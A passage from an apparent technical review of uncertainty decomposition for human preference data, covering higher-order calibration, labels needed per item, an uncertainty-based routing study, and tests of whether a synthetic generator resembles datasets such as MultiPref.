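Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if a model is higher-order calibrated, its aleatoric estimate equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of the pairs in the group. Its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence between each pair's true probabilities and the group's average. For example, if half the pairs in a group have a preference probability of 0.2 and half have 0.8, the correct output consists of those two values with equal weight. The variance then splits into

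$$0.25 = \underbrace{0.16}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{0.09}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The theorem holds however the true probabilities arise, even if the prior is wrong or the reward model has the wrong form. This makes it unusually well suited to human data.

The guarantee covers averages over a group, not individual pairs. A model that put the entire dataset in one group and output the overall distribution of probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which pairs need more votes. "Epistemic" here means variation among pairs that the model fails to distinguish, which more votes may not remove if the model lacks a relevant feature.

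### How many labels per item

Checking the guarantee requires multiple independent labels for each item. With $k$ labels per item, one can recover the first $k$ moments of the distribution of probabilities in a group, which are the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^k$. Variance depends only on $p$ and $p^2$, so two labels are enough. Two independent votes differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so a group's average aleatoric variance is half its rate of disagreement. In the example above, two votes would differ on 32 per cent of pairs, which gives an average aleatoric variance of 0.16.

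Estimating a group's average variance also requires enough pairs. The bound that Ahdritz and colleagues derive requires about 74,000 pairs, with two labels each, to estimate it to within 0.025 with 95 per cent confidence. A standard bound applied directly to the disagreement rate requires only about 740, because it doesn't involve estimating the whole distribution of two-vote outcomes.

Entropy requires more labels per item because a polynomial can only approximate it. Halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of labels per item by about 2.6, and the bound on the number of items grows exponentially with the number of labels. An estimate of the full distribution that matches the $k$-label outcomes can still have an average error of up to $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ in the preference probability, which is 0.25 for four labels and 0.05 for 100.

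Ahdritz and colleagues tested a simple way to achieve this kind of calibration. They took a trained image classifier, grouped images by its top class and confidence, and collected the votes on a separate set of images in each group. They used each group's vote fractions as its predicted distribution. Of the two datasets, CIFAR-10H has at least 50 labels per image, and FER+ has ten labels for the emotion on each face. The table shows the average error in estimated aleatoric entropy.

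| Labels per image | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 3 | | 0.217 |
| 4 | | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.158 | |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | |

An ordinary ensemble of eight networks, trained with one label per image, had an error of 0.308 on CIFAR-10H. By this measure, two labels per image were therefore no better than one, while five halved the error. Much of the error with few labels is the bias described at the start of this section, since the entropy of one vote is always zero and the entropy of two is usually too low. The true values are also computed from votes, with only ten per image on FER+, so the error of 0.041 there understates the distance from the pool's real entropy.

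(The CIFAR-10H errors are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the average entropy of those labels is 0.17. With one label, every estimate is zero, so the error should equal the average entropy. On FER+ it does, at about 0.6.)

### The routing study, on synthetic and real data

*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* uses higher-order calibration to decide when a cheap model should pass a question to an expensive source, such as a larger model or human experts. It splits the cheap model's expected loss into an irreducible part, which even a perfect predictor would incur, and a reducible part. Passing a question on can remove only the reducible part, so the router does so when that part exceeds the extra cost. It can also decline to answer, at a fixed penalty, when that penalty is lower than the expected loss plus any extra cost of every other choice.

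The study proves that when calibration error is small, this rule's average cost is almost as low as that of any rule that uses only the cheap model's prediction. The guarantee holds for many loss functions and prices without retraining.

On the synthetic problem described in the first section, with 100 labels for each calibration input, the method clearly beat routing by total uncertainty. It had no comparable advantage on three human-labeled datasets: CIFAR-10H, SNLI (five labels per sentence pair) and ChaosNLI (100 labels per example). It did beat total uncertainty when the original model's probabilities were inaccurate, but most of that gain disappeared after ordinary calibration, so little of it came from separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

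The researchers found that total and irreducible loss were highly correlated across groups in the real data, so ranking groups by one is a good substitute for ranking them by the other. They suspect that the training or the grouping caused this correlation, because irreducible loss varied considerably from item to item. Two synthetic problems support this suspicion. In one, irreducible loss varied widely, but total uncertainty still worked almost as well because the model predicted values near 0.5 where its errors were largest. In the other, the best possible router using ten groups based on the input beat the best one using 30 groups based on the model's prediction.

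Having too few labels can also create a correlation. In the experiments, the researchers treated the observed vote shares as the true probabilities, although they recommend a correction when votes are few. Under squared loss with $k$ votes, this subtracts $p(1-p)/k$ from the estimated irreducible loss on average and adds the same amount to the reducible loss, so noisier items appear to have more reducible loss. With SNLI's five labels, a fifth of the noise is counted as reducible loss. The effect is negligible with 47 or more labels, so it can't explain the results on the other two datasets.

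Lail did find an advantage for epistemic ranking on ChaosNLI, but in an experiment that varied the number of visible labels per item. The routing study did not vary the evidence this way. Both results fit the view that decomposition helps when ignorance varies separately from disagreement. A synthetic generator can create this separate variation, which may be missing from a real dataset.

### What preference datasets can support

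MultiPref has enough votes to check a variance decomposition. If a researcher divided its 10,000 pairs into ten equal groups by a reward model's output, each group would have 1,000 pairs with four votes each, enough to estimate the group's average aleatoric variance fairly well but not to estimate entropy precisely or to test individual pairs. A dataset with one vote per pair can't be used for this check. Neither can a dataset that combines several votes into one label, such as the HelpSteer3 data used to train the models in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*.

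The votes must also be independent draws from the pool. If the dataset's creators remove divided pairs, the remaining votes agree too often. The check will then attribute too little uncertainty to disagreement and too much to the model's failure to distinguish pairs, so a correct model would appear to fail and one that ignored disagreement might pass. Ties require either a third outcome in the calculation or a rule for excluding them, and excluding them changes the pool that the results describe.

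### Testing whether a generator resembles the data

A researcher can use the same votes to test a generator. The simplest method is to simulate as many votes per pair as the real dataset has and compare how often each split occurs in the real and simulated data. Comparing only the overall rate of disagreement is not enough, as two imaginary datasets with four votes per pair show.

| Preference probabilities | 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 |
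|---|---|---|---|
| 0.884 on every pair | 61% | 33% | 6% |
| 0.5 on 45% of pairs, unanimous on the rest | 61% | 22% | 17% |

Annotators divide on 39 per cent of pairs in both. In the first dataset, everyone faces the same mild disagreement, while in the second, some pairs are deeply divisive and the others are settled. Writing $v$ for the true variance $p(1-p)$ of a pair, the shares of 2–2 and 3–1 votes are

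$$P(2\text{–}2) = 6\,\mathbb{E}[v^2], \qquad P(3\text{–}1) = 4\,\mathbb{E}[v] - 8\,\mathbb{E}[v^2].$$

Four votes per pair therefore determine both the average aleatoric variance and how much it varies between pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of each share is at most half a percentage point, so the comparison can rule out many generators. It should use the individual votes and treat ties the same way on both sides. The published figure of 39 per cent for MultiPref is unsuitable because it excludes pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

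A generator can match the overall splits and still put disagreement on the wrong pairs. To check for this, a researcher could repeat the comparison separately for pairs that differ mainly in length, in format or in whether a response refuses the request. If length affects disagreement as much as the hand-labeled causes suggest, a generator that made disagreement independent of length would fail this test.

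The remaining comparison is between how often two people disagree on a question and how often one person answers it differently when asked again. In a generator with a single true reward and independent votes, the two rates are equal. If the first rate is higher in the real data, the generator must include annotator types to reproduce the difference. With votes coded as 0 and 1, half the difference is the between-annotator variance.

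MultiPref and HelpSteer2 provide only the first rate, because each vote on a pair comes from a different person. About 1,000 repeated questions would be enough to estimate the second rate for a whole dataset to within 2.5 percentage points, if that rate is around 20 per cent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in separate sessions, varying equivalent wordings and randomising the order. Reversing the order of the responses the second time would be especially useful, because an annotator who always clicks the first response would then contradict themselves instead of appearing perfectly consistent.
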